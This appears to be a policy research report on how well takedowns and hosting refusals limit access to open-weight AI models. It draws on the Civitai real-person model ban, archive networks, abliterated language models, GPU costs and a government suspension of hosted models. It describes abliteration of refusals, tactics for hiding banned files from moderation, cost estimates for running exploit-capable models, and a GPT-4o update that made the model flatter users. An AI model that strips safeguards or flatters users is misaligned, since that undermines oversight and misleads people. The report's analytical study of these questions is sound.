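In 2026, Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project known for software that removes models' refusals. Heretic deleted its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Like Stanford, which had complied in 2023, Heretic was an identifiable group with other work to protect. The notice could not affect copies that other people held.

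In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had also removed a model that its maker marketed for cyberattacks. The removed model may have stayed unavailable, but many similar ones remained up, so someone who wanted such a model could choose another.

People who archive models don't assume that copies last. *LibreAGI* (2026), an article on the Korean PyTorch forum, describes a members-only torrent site of that name, which aims to preserve the models most likely to disappear. If an uploader deletes a model and nobody has kept a copy, it is lost. Members earn credits for sharing their copies, at four times the normal rate when only one copy of a model is left. At the end of November 2026 the site listed 33 files or sets of files, 23 of them models that don't refuse requests. But all 30 of the original repositories were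 still on Hugging Face without access restrictions, so the site had not yet had to replace a model that a hub had removed.

Torrents can also stop working. On llama.garden, an index of model torrents, users can report that a torrent has no seeders, meaning that nobody is sharing the complete file and they cannot download it. A model can therefore become unavailable to ordinary users without anyone having taken it down, although someone may still have a private copy.

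Other archivists copy models before there is any sign of trouble. A Hugging Face account called backups keeps copies of other developers' models, including one from DeepSeek with 685 billion weights. Even a very large model may therefore be saved.

### How well "permanent within hours" holds up

About a week after Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, 404 Media concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". People often make the same claim about published weights in general. It combines two claims, that copies spread quickly and that they last, and the evidence for the first is much better.

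| Model | Time online before removal began | First full copy elsewhere | Latest evidence of copies or derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | At most 4 days after the leak | The leaked torrent itself; a fast mirror 90 minutes after Meta cut the link | New derivative 6 weeks after the leak |
| WizardLM-2 | A few hours | Within the same few hours | About a week after release |
| VibeVoice, large version | 9 days | By the day of removal | 11 months after removal |
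| Mage-Flow | Probably 8 days or more | Before removal | After removal, exact date unknown |

In all four cases, someone had posted a public copy elsewhere by the day the developer acted or within hours of it. A developer that publishes a popular model by mistake should therefore assume it has a few hours at most to withdraw the model before copies spread. The WizardLM-2 team acted fairly quickly despite having no warning, but not in time to prevent copies.

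Only VibeVoice provides evidence over a long period, and eleven months is too short to show that copies last permanently. More importantly, the accounts of the three Microsoft cases describe the company deleting its own pages, not asking anyone else to delete theirs. Microsoft had released VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT license, which allows anyone to redistribute them, so it would have had little basis for a copyright complaint. M-vdBerg offered to take the Mage-Flow mirror down if a rights holder asked. These copies survived a developer's decision to stop distributing a model, but that doesn't show whether they would have survived a determined effort by Hugging Face, GitHub and a government to remove them. LLaMA is only a weak test of this because Meta let the matter drop after GitHub restored the script.

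It is therefore safer to say that a popular model becomes impossible to recall within hours or days, without claiming to know how many people will still be able to find it a year later. None of these cases has user counts from before and after the withdrawal, so they cannot show whether Microsoft prevented 5 percent of VibeVoice's use or 80 percent.

Case reports also make removal in general look less effective than it is. Suppose developers withdraw 100 models and copies of only 20 reappear. Journalists and forum users will write about those 20, since there is little to say about an obscure model that disappeared. Someone who reads all the reports will see only failures, although removal succeeded in 80 percent of cases. The real success rate is unknown, but the survival formula suggests it could be high for models with a few dozen downloads.

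The models in these reports were also popular and small enough for many people to use. Mage-Flow needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, and one user ran even the largest LLaMA on a single data-center chip. Fewer people would casually save a copy of a model that fills 1.5 terabytes, but the DeepSeek backup shows that one collector might be enough to preserve it.

None of the four models was known to be a threshold hazard. If a government announced that a newly published model could help a novice make a biological weapon, hubs would probably remove copies much faster than they removed VibeVoice, and some archivists would not want to be responsible for keeping it online. But the announcement would also identify the file for anyone looking for such a model.

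## What platform data show about bans, copies and visibility

Case reports mostly leave out models that were removed and never reappeared. Studies of whole platforms cover thousands of models, including many that no journalist has noticed. Their data also help separate three outcomes of a ban: whether the file is still publicly available, whether a newcomer can find it, and how many people use it. A ban could leave every file online somewhere and still halve use if enough people gave up looking. Researchers have measured the first outcome several times, the second only indirectly, and the third hardly at all.

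### Counting image models on eight hubs

The broadest measurement covers text-to-image models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) identified 23,947 models whose makers advertised them for uses that model hubs prohibit or restrict. The models come from eight hubs and date from October 2022 to May 2026. About 95 percent are LoRAs.

The researchers read the rules of seven hubs and grouped everything that any of them restricts into ten prohibited categories. The eighth hub, CivArchive, publishes no rules. They searched the hubs with 99 keywords and found 42,906 candidates. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify 28,948 text-to-image models from the descriptions and sample images, and to sort these models by advertised use. It placed 23,947 of them in at least one prohibited category.

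Two experts checked GPT-5's work on a random sample of 500 models at each step. In the first step, every model GPT-5 accepted was a text-to-image model, but it missed about 10 percent of such models. In the second, 88 percent of its category labels were correct, and it found 94 percent of the labels the experts assigned. GPT-5 made some mistakes by misreading warnings. For example, when one maker discouraged using a model for political manipulation, GPT-5 treated the warning as an offer of that use.

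The total probably undercounts models that break some hub's rules, because a keyword search misses models whose makers hide their purpose. It also greatly overstates the number of dangerous models, because it includes any use that even one hub restricts. For example, 38 percent of the models are labelled for intellectual property infringement, which includes drawing well-known cartoon characters. About 76 percent produce sexual content, much of which some hubs allow. Only 935 models, or 4 percent, imitate real people, and 1,105 are labelled for minors in sexual contexts.

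The researchers also generated images with 170 of the models. On prompts that matched the advertised use, an AI judge rated their images an average of 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 3.07 for images from the general models on which the 170 were built. The general models could therefore already produce much of this material.

### What "mirrored" and "still reachable" mean

Wang and colleagues report that 40.76 percent of the models were mirrored across hubs. The study counts each copy as a separate model, so this figure is the share of all 23,947 records that are copies, according to the site that lists them. It is not the share of original models that were copied. For example, if a hub has one model and another site copies it, one of the two records is a mirror, so the share is 50 percent even though every original has a copy.

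CivArchive accounts for 8,318 of the 9,760 mirrored records, and SeaArt, TensorArt and LiblibAI account for the other 1,442. CivArchive takes all its entries from other hubs, so 100 percent of its records are mirrored by design. Without CivArchive, the overall share of records that are mirrored drops to 9 percent.

CivArchive is mainly an index of model descriptions and links to files on other sites, so an entry there isn't necessarily a second copy of the file. About 69 percent of its entries had a direct download link, and nearly all of those included a link back to Civitai. Judging by the study's breakdown of links, between 25 and 42 percent of entries linked directly to a file somewhere other than Civitai. Many entries also listed a page on SeaArt, which stores files itself.

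The study's other main figure is that 11.99 percent of models stayed reachable after a ban. This is the share of CivArchive's 8,318 entries that were for models Civitai had removed (997 entries).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records that are copies, all hubs | 9,760 of 23,947 | 40.76% |
| Records that are copies, without CivArchive | 1,442 of 15,629 | 9.2% |
| CivArchive entries for models removed from Civitai | 997 of 8,318 | 11.99% |
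| The same entries as a share of all records | 997 of 23,947 | 4.2% |

The 997 entries show that many models outlast a ban, but none of these figures gives the chance that a banned model survives. Calculating that would require knowing how many such models Civitai had banned in total. If it was 2,000, about half survived on CivArchive, and if it was 20,000, only 5 percent did. A model that Civitai deleted before anyone archived it would not appear in the data.

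### The day after Civitai changed its rules

On April 23, 2025, Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned several kinds of fetish content and depictions of self-harm. It also stopped users from earning money with content showing real people and made such content harder to find.

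The next day, hundreds of Civitai models appeared on CivArchive. Wang and colleagues found that 62 percent of the models dated April 2025 were on CivArchive, and that 79 percent of those had arrived from Civitai on April 24. The April 24 arrivals therefore make up nearly half of the study's models for that month. There must have been at least about 580 of them, since makers published 451 new models on Civitai itself in April.

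The study describes this as a rapid migration and suggests that the new rules may have influenced where developers published. But developers don't seem to have left Civitai, where they published 446 new models of this kind in May, almost as many as in April. It is also hard to see why so many separate people would move their work on the same day to a site that mostly links to files elsewhere. A bulk import, in which someone ran a program to copy Civitai's listings, fits the evidence better. The rule change may still have prompted the import, if archivists expected deletions and hurried to save what they could.

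The researchers could check whether the roughly 5,000 image models they classified as harmless also appeared on CivArchive in large numbers on April 24. If they did, it was probably a general import. If only models that broke the new rules appeared, someone must have selected them.

Download figures don't show whether users moved from Civitai to CivArchive. The average model on CivArchive shows 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, but the most popular entry, with 19 million downloads, is CivArchive's listing of a model from SeaArt. CivArchive probably copied such totals from the original pages along with the descriptions, so they would include downloads from before any ban.

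### The ban on models of real people

Civitai went much further in May 2025, when it banned models made to imitate real people. The scale of the problem was already well known. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 Civitai models tagged "celebrity", which people had downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 33,804 using Civitai's own marker for models of identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues also examined about 2,100 such models on Civitai and Hugging Face more closely and found that 96 percent depicted women.

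Relatively few people supplied these models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Making one took as few as 20 pictures of a person, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with that equipment could therefore replace a deleted model fairly easily, but many people who had only downloaded models would have had to learn how to make one.

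Commercial and legal pressure led Civitai to ban models of real people in May. The site announced that it would stop taking credit cards on May 23, after which users could no longer use cards to start memberships or buy the currency they spent on generating images, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. Civitai partly blamed the ban on new regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The outlet expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

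Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users had begun organizing an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May and sped up after the announcement. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that the group had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that transferred models in batches.

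According to the article, which uses data from Wagner and Cetinic, Civitai deleted 50,000 or more models. The number of such models had probably grown since the earlier counts, which run to around the end of 2024. Two months after the ban, just over 5,000 of the deleted models, or about one in ten, were available on Hugging Face. This is the closest figure to a survival rate in any of these studies, because it comes from checking which models on a list of deleted ones are still online.

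The 5,000 figure may understate how much survived, because the archivists were still working and copies on other sites or private disks aren't counted. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first. Based on figures from Hawkins and colleagues, the top 100 celebrity models made up 0.3 percent of the total before the ban but almost 10 percent of downloads. An archive with a tenth of the models could therefore meet far more than a tenth of the demand.

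### Hidden on one site, searchable on another

The archivists gave the files on Hugging Face generic names such as "Test model", so someone who searched there for a celebrity's name would not find them. But the group also built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name, its former address on Civitai or its hash, an identifier computed from the file's contents. The website then showed sample images and links to the copies.

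Wang and colleagues found the same arrangement behind CivArchive in 2026. They traced 3,820 files to 942 collections on Hugging Face belonging to only 424 accounts. About 80 percent of the collections had no description or an empty one. Two held the same 9,982 files, just under Hugging Face's limit of 10,000 files per folder. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, so missing descriptions help keep such files online.

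This system is vulnerable because a few hundred accounts on one hub, Hugging Face, held the files, and Civitai had a hash for every model it had deleted. Hugging Face could compare those hashes with its own files and automatically remove exact copies, much as Facebook did with the video of the 2019 Christchurch attack. An uploader can avoid a match by changing the file slightly, but the archive's search by hash would then also stop working for that model.

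Hugging Face did much less than that in July 2025. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models, including one that produced sexual content resembling a teenage actress, were still up more than a week after 404 Media's article. That model had been online for almost five months. When the journalists sent a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models and didn't ban the main uploaders. So the persistence of these files is weak evidence about what a hub could achieve if it tried. In Civitai data running to December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues came across no photorealistic models of minors and judged that the site enforced its ban on them well.

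Transformer's reporters easily found the banned models, but they already knew about the search site from 404 Media. Regular users of a forum for such images also seem able to find them. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual images of a particular person. Of the models that users shared there between late January and early March 2026, 98.7 percent came through a single archive site. Of those, 63.0 percent had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

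Months after the ban, a committed community was routinely finding deleted models. It depended almost entirely on one index, so losing that index would have disrupted it at least temporarily. There is still no good measurement of how easily people outside the community can find deleted models. A direct test would ask people who have never used these sites to find a particular deleted model, and record how many succeed and how long it takes. No such study seems to have been published.

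### Language models without refusals

Hugging Face also has thousands of language models whose makers have removed their refusals. One common method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that leads a model to refuse a request and suppresses it. Estimates of how many there are depend on what one counts:

- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, and Hugging Face had put a content warning on 16.5 percent.
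- 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies that people uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026.
- Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 in July 2026, counting only models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

The July count includes only tagged models, so the lower number does not mean that Hugging Face had removed half of the models.

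Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for that. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for cyberattacks. Another version by the same maker, also without GLM-5.3's usual refusals, stayed on the site, and visitors could download it after accepting conditions. A different developer's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, stayed up too, and its makers said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed only the one model and got no answer.

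One removal is not enough evidence to infer Hugging Face's policy. But if the platform mainly acts on how a maker describes a model, a maker can keep the same weights online by choosing a blander name. The removal also did little to limit access to the capability. In September, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

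A larger removal may have happened with less publicity. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52 percent of the compressed copies, which matter because they run on ordinary computers. One of the three, with 936 copies (11 percent of all the copies in the study), has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Other accounts had probably copied many of the same models, since each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average. Nobody seems to have checked how many of these models became unavailable or whether people used them less afterward.

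### Software and paid services

A model can also reach people who never visit a hub, because developers build it into their own software. 10a Labs identified 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend language models that do not refuse requests, and classified a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

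The timing gives some indirect evidence about visibility. In November 2025, Heretic's software made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command, and the number of new original models rose from about 89 a month to 338. But the number of projects had already begun rising faster in the middle of the year, which coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model from its own library with one command. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43 percent of the projects, compared with 14 percent for direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the projects used one family of models that is available in Ollama's library by default.

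Developers therefore seem to choose models that are easy to install, and a few convenient models matter more than thousands of obscure ones. This supports GitHub's argument to NTIA that material becomes widely available only when people discover it. Removing one model family from a popular library might reduce use more than deleting hundreds of rarely used files. The evidence is only that the changes happened at the same time, though, and interest in running any kind of AI model at home may have grown in the same months.

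Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used 216 of the image models in their study. Most of the projects they could classify were general tools for making images or training models. Only 15 were designed for harmful services, such as pornographic chat or fake influencer accounts. One of the chat projects included a character described as a 17-year-old girl.

They also found 3,930 listings of these models at two companies that generate images for paying customers, all but two at Runware. Of the listings, 151 were for models that imitate real people, and 1,517 came from CivArchive's entries. Customers don't need a graphics card or a copy of the file, but the company can remove a model for all of them at once or filter what it produces. In a small test with six models, the best of five filters detected 96 percent of unsafe attempts, while a widely available one detected 17 percent.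 The companies don't publish how often customers use each model.

### Whether fewer people used the banned models

The only before-and-after figures on use appear to come from an article by a Civitai user, *Beyond the Peak* (2025). It reports that people published 6.15 million generated images on the site in March 2025, before the new rules, and 5.50 million in June. The monthly total fell by 11 percent, and the daily average by about 8 percent because March is a day longer.

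The drop is a poor measure of the ban's effect. The figures cover all public images on Civitai, including landscapes and cartoons, and March was the peak. Some users may have generated less because they could no longer pay by card. Others may have switched to generating images on their own computers, where nobody counts them. Use of the banned models could have fallen by much more than 8 percent, or hardly at all.

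Hubs and archive sites have better data. A researcher could total the downloads of Civitai's deleted models in the months before the ban and compare them with downloads of the surviving copies afterward. Economists have made similar comparisons for piracy sites that internet providers blocked. The Civitai comparison would miss privately shared files and models people had already saved, so it would measure new downloads better than use.

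The number of users is also an incomplete measure of harm. On the 4chan board, Cui and colleagues found that a small group of active producers fulfilled other people's requests, and the busiest made 780 images and videos in 41 days. If a ban keeps out a hundred beginners who can ask such a producer instead, it prevents less harm than the fall in users suggests, and stopping a few producers could prevent more.

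Much of the abuse no longer requires a model of a specific person, so a hub cannot prevent it by deleting every celebrity LoRA. About 56 percent of the 24,105 images and videos in the study showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent of targets in earlier research. Newer video models can animate a single photograph, and Wan, a family of general models, produced two thirds of the videos.

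## Where published weights still depend on companies

The image models that people saved from Civitai run on a single graphics card at home. The largest language models need far more memory, so many of their users depend on cloud and hosting companies, which can refuse to serve them. The effect of a refusal depends mainly on the model's size and how easily the customer can go elsewhere.

### How much memory a model needs

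Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page lists 753 billion weights. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai's headline figure for this family of models is 744 billion, which gives the same chip counts as those below. At one byte (8 bits) per weight, the model takes up about 753 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 377. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 8-bit version needs at least ten chips and the 4-bit version at least five. Five chips would leave only 23 gigabytes for working memory, which holds the text the model is processing and grows with longer texts and more simultaneous users, so a renter would want a few more.

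A model with 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on the graphics card of many home computers.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026 and $0.48 for an RTX 4090, a gaming card. The table uses these prices and includes GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open-weight model that Z.ai released in August.

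| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | A small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 753 billion | 320 billion | 7 billion |
| Memory at 8 bits | 753 GB | 320 GB | 7 GB |
| Memory at 4 bits | 377 GB | 160 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Fewest chips for the 4-bit version | 5 H100s | 3 H100s | 1 gaming card |
| Rent per hour | $19.60 | $11.76 | $0.48 |
| Download time at 100 megabits per second | 8 hours | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

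Renters often pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index price of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53.

These prices would not deter a serious criminal. On ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks, or about one in eight, with up to two hours for each. If five rented H100s ran the model as fast as in Z.ai's test, eight attempts would cost about $325 at most. Rental companies can therefore limit misuse mainly by turning customers away.

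Someone who has the weights and can tolerate slow output may not need a rental company. GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of one), but all of them must be available because the selection keeps changing. They can be kept in a workstation's ordinary memory, which is slower than a graphics chip's. At 4 bits per weight, the computer reads about 20 gigabytes per token, so memory that delivers 200 gigabytes a second allows at most ten tokens a second. That is too slow for running many cyberattacks at once but fast enough for one person asking questions about a weapon, so dependence on companies is weakest for some threshold hazards.

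### From the original file to an audience

A small team that wants to publish a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals first needs the original file. If Hugging Face has removed that file, the team has to find a mirror and check that nobody has tampered with the copy, which might take a few hours for a popular model.

The team then needs computing power to alter the model. Abliteration takes little more than the machines needed to run the model, and ten H100s would cost about $940 for a full day. Training a LoRA also takes relatively little memory beyond what the original model needs. Conventionally training every weight takes much more, because the software stores several extra numbers for each one. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, GLM-5.3 would need 12 terabytes of memory. That would take about 150 H100s and cost nearly $600 an hour. This may be why so few of the derivatives on the model's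 page in early September had further training, though the short time since the weights' release, little more than a week, may also explain it.

A cloud company's refusal matters more for an order of 150 chips than for an order of ten. The larger order stands out and few companies can fill it at short notice, whereas the smaller one looks like ordinary business. Sarı found that only 30 percent of H100 listings were confirmed as available, which further limits the choice of supplier.

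Next, the team has to store the altered model and send it to people, and a hub does both. Without one, sending the 4-bit version to 1,000 people means transferring 377 terabytes, which would cost about $19,000 at an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte. For a 7-billion-weight model, 1,000 downloads would cost $175. The team can avoid the charge with a torrent, or with a storage company that doesn't bill for downloads, as Shawn Presser did with LLaMA. A hub's refusal therefore makes distribution less convenient and perhaps delays it by a few days.

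The audience is the hardest thing to replace. A torrent has no search page that thousands of developers visit every day, and anyone who finds it must still trust the uploader and have somewhere to run a 377-gigabyte file. With a large model, the team reaches far more people if a company runs the derivative and sells access to it.

### What an identity check adds

A cloud company can require proof of identity before it rents out machines. This leaves a record for investigators, deters people who fear being named, and makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. But an identity check doesn't show which model the customer will run. Customers can encrypt stored weights, and a company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally inspect what runs on them.

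Refused customers can also try other companies. EconoTimes' sample of advertised H100 prices came from 34 companies. If each had a 95 percent chance of recognizing and refusing a dangerous customer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.95^34, or about 83 percent. That figure would be lower if the companies shared lists of banned customers, because their refusals would no longer be independent, or if the customer was reluctant to send identity documents to dozens of companies. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often such checks stop anyone from running a harmful model.

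### Selling access to modified models

Abliteration AI, a startup in Palo Alto, sells access to the kind of model the hypothetical team wanted to make. It launched a version of GLM-5.3 with most refusals removed in early September 2026, soon after Z.ai published the original. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported that the startup advertised its version for offensive hacking and security tests that other models refuse to help with. Customers don't receive the modified weights. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the startup runs the model itself, and other companies were already selling access to similarly altered models.

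Abliteration AI blocks sexual content involving children and content about self-harm. It leaves most other limits to its customers, who can pay for tools to set their own rules and log usage. It doesn't store ordinary customers' requests or the model's answers, which protects security firms' confidential work but may leave investigators without evidence after an attack. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* noted that the startup had no robust identity verification yet. The startup told Fame Systems that such checks are poor at telling legitimate use from abuse, and warned that access barriers could exclude smaller providers. It has a commercial interest in that view, though checks that look only at identity are indeed poor at telling legitimate use from abuse.

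*Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) reports that no supplier had put the company out of business by October 23, when it launched the cheaper version. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites, and developers were still rushing to fix them.

These businesses show that some people would rather rent a modified model than run one, but not how many. Image abuse provides better evidence of scale. Research by the analysis firm Graphika, cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that 34 providers of synthetic sexual images made without consent had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Not every visitor made an image, but very few of them could have set up a model themselves. Wang and colleagues' count of nearly 4,000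 listings at two paid image generators also suggests that many people use such services.

Hosts of this kind give a derivative a large audience, but that audience loses access if the host closes or the host's suppliers cut it off. Z.ai's license includes one such control. According to an article on the license, also titled *GLM-5.3*, a company selling access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months. The condition covers the largest cloud companies, which have the most to lose from a scandal, and exempts small ones like Abliteration AI.

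### A few video models and a few sites

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a small number of companies largely determine how people misuse video generators. They picked the ten families of open-weight video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models, separating sexual from other content.

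Two model families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86 percent of the results on the sexual Reddit forums and 40 percent on the others. On Civitai and its archive, Wan alone accounted for 62 percent of the results for sexual models. Search results are a rough measure of use, and the study uses sexual content in general as a proxy for content made without consent. Wan also accounted for 91 percent of the results for ordinary video on Civitai, compared with 94 percent for sexual video, so its popularity there may simply reflect its quality.

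The study's comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion, an image model, better shows what a developer can change. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 but apparently not for the versions before and after it. On Civitai, the researchers found 37,075 derivatives of version 1 tagged as sexual, 186 of version 2 and 19,015 of its successor, SDXL. They acknowledge that differences in design and users' tastes may explain part of the gap. Version 1 also remained available to users who disliked version 2. Filtering the data made version 2 a poor tool for producing sexual images but may not have reduced the total number produced.

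Kamachee and colleagues reply to the objection that such measures are pointless once other models are public. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although determined users could still find the pirated material. This supports the idea that obstacles affect casual users, many of whom are teenagers in the case of sexual deepfakes. Nobody has run a similar test for AI models, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

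A company that keeps a model on its own servers may still fail to stop misuse. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of Grok, a model hosted by xAI, to make sexual images of people without their consent. Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour. xAI could have prevented this centrally, but its safeguards were inadequate.

### Banning companies from hosting unapproved models

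A government could leave private downloads unregulated but forbid companies to host or use models it had not approved. Individuals could still get the weights, but building a business on them would be hard. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* makes the related proposal that legal obligations extend to companies that run open-weight models for others. Such a rule would be a large change in the United States. Gizmodo reported in September that a new federal framework for voluntary safety checks exempted open models, and that no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards.

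A ban on running a model would probably work well against established companies, assuming a government has the legal authority to impose it. A bank could secretly run a banned model on its own servers, but its employees might report it, and the bank would risk a great deal for a small advantage. A public service such as Abliteration AI would be even easier to find because it has to advertise.

Private hosting by people who already intend to break the law is much harder to stop. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that it is hard even to get a full picture of how people use models on their own computers. A criminal group with a few rented machines is only slightly more visible. The rule could therefore deprive defenders of a model that attackers kept. Hugging Face, which turned to an open-weight model while investigating its own break-in,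 might have had to do without one.

Foreign hosts are a further problem. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, it offered the model as Ox-Alpha through OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services that give access to many models. According to Internet Info Agency's *Zhipu AI Open-Sources GLM-5.3-Flash Multimodal Model with 320B Total Parameters* (2026), Ox-Alpha became the most used model on both, and Chinese-made chips handled all of its traffic. A Chinese host can therefore serve many customers without American hardware. The US government could still order American intermediaries and payment processors to cut off a foreign host. That would make the host less convenient to use, but people willing to pay in other ways could deal with it directly.

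Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified several times in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable. A Chinese company might publish the original, an American might remove its refusals, and a host in a third country might sell access. Each government could then act only against the party in its own country.

### Which models and users a refusal slows

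The memory barrier weakens as developers get more ability out of smaller models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that a gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. GLM-5.3-Flash, a recent example, has less than half as many weights as GLM-5.2. Z.ai says it outperforms GLM-5.2 in all of the company's evaluations at a tenth of the price (van Weelie, 2026, *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3-Flash*).

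A dangerous skill may take longer to reach small models than general ability does. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so Flash could outperform GLM-5.2 and still be worse at writing attacks than GLM-5.3, whose release Z.ai delayed. Even so, policymakers should assume that a policy that depends on the size of today's models will lose much of its effect on home users in about a year.

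The card in Epoch AI's estimate has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of roughly 50 billion weights at 4 bits each. For models below that size, a cloud company's refusal makes little difference to someone who owns such a card, and only hubs and search engines can slow the spread of derivatives. Specialized biological models that run on a single card are the extreme case, because they may pose a threshold hazard.

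When companies refuse to host a model with hundreds of billions of weights, they most affect casual users and small firms, who can't run it themselves. Many will give up if the well-known hosts don't offer it. A skilled team would probably lose a few days and perhaps a few thousand dollars finding another provider, unless it wanted to retrain the whole model. But if that team then opens a hosted service, casual users no longer need the companies that refused. Companies therefore have to keep refusing after the first derivative appears, and the new host's suppliers have to refuse to serve it too.

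## How long withholding works and what it costs

The provider of a hosted model can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. This control prevents less harm once someone else publishes an equally capable model, which has recently taken roughly two to seven months. Until then, people with good reasons to use the model need the provider's permission or must do without it.

### Switching a model off

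In April 2025, OpenAI used its control over GPT-4o's unpublished weights to withdraw an update that had made the model flatter its users. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the previous version three days later. Users didn't have to delete or install anything. If OpenAI had published the updated weights, it could have offered a corrected version but couldn't have made anyone switch to it.

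Governments can also use a provider's control over its models. On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, while Mythos 5, a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, was offered only to vetted organizations. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign.

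The dispute was about a jailbreak. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, Anthropic complied within hours but publicly disagreed about how serious the problem was, while the White House adviser David Sacks blamed the company for declining to fix it on the government's terms. On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted US organizations, including federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. Fable 5 came back the next day with extra guardrails that pass some cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

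No takedown of published weights has been nearly this fast and far-reaching. But the shutdown also cut off American customers, whom the directive didn't cover. A business that had built a product on Fable 5 had no copy to use instead for nearly three weeks.

The shutdown had no effect on other developers' models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 while Fable 5 was offline. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that debating whether to restrict Mythos no longer had much point. Whether that was true in June depends on how far behind open-weight models were.

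### Measuring the lag

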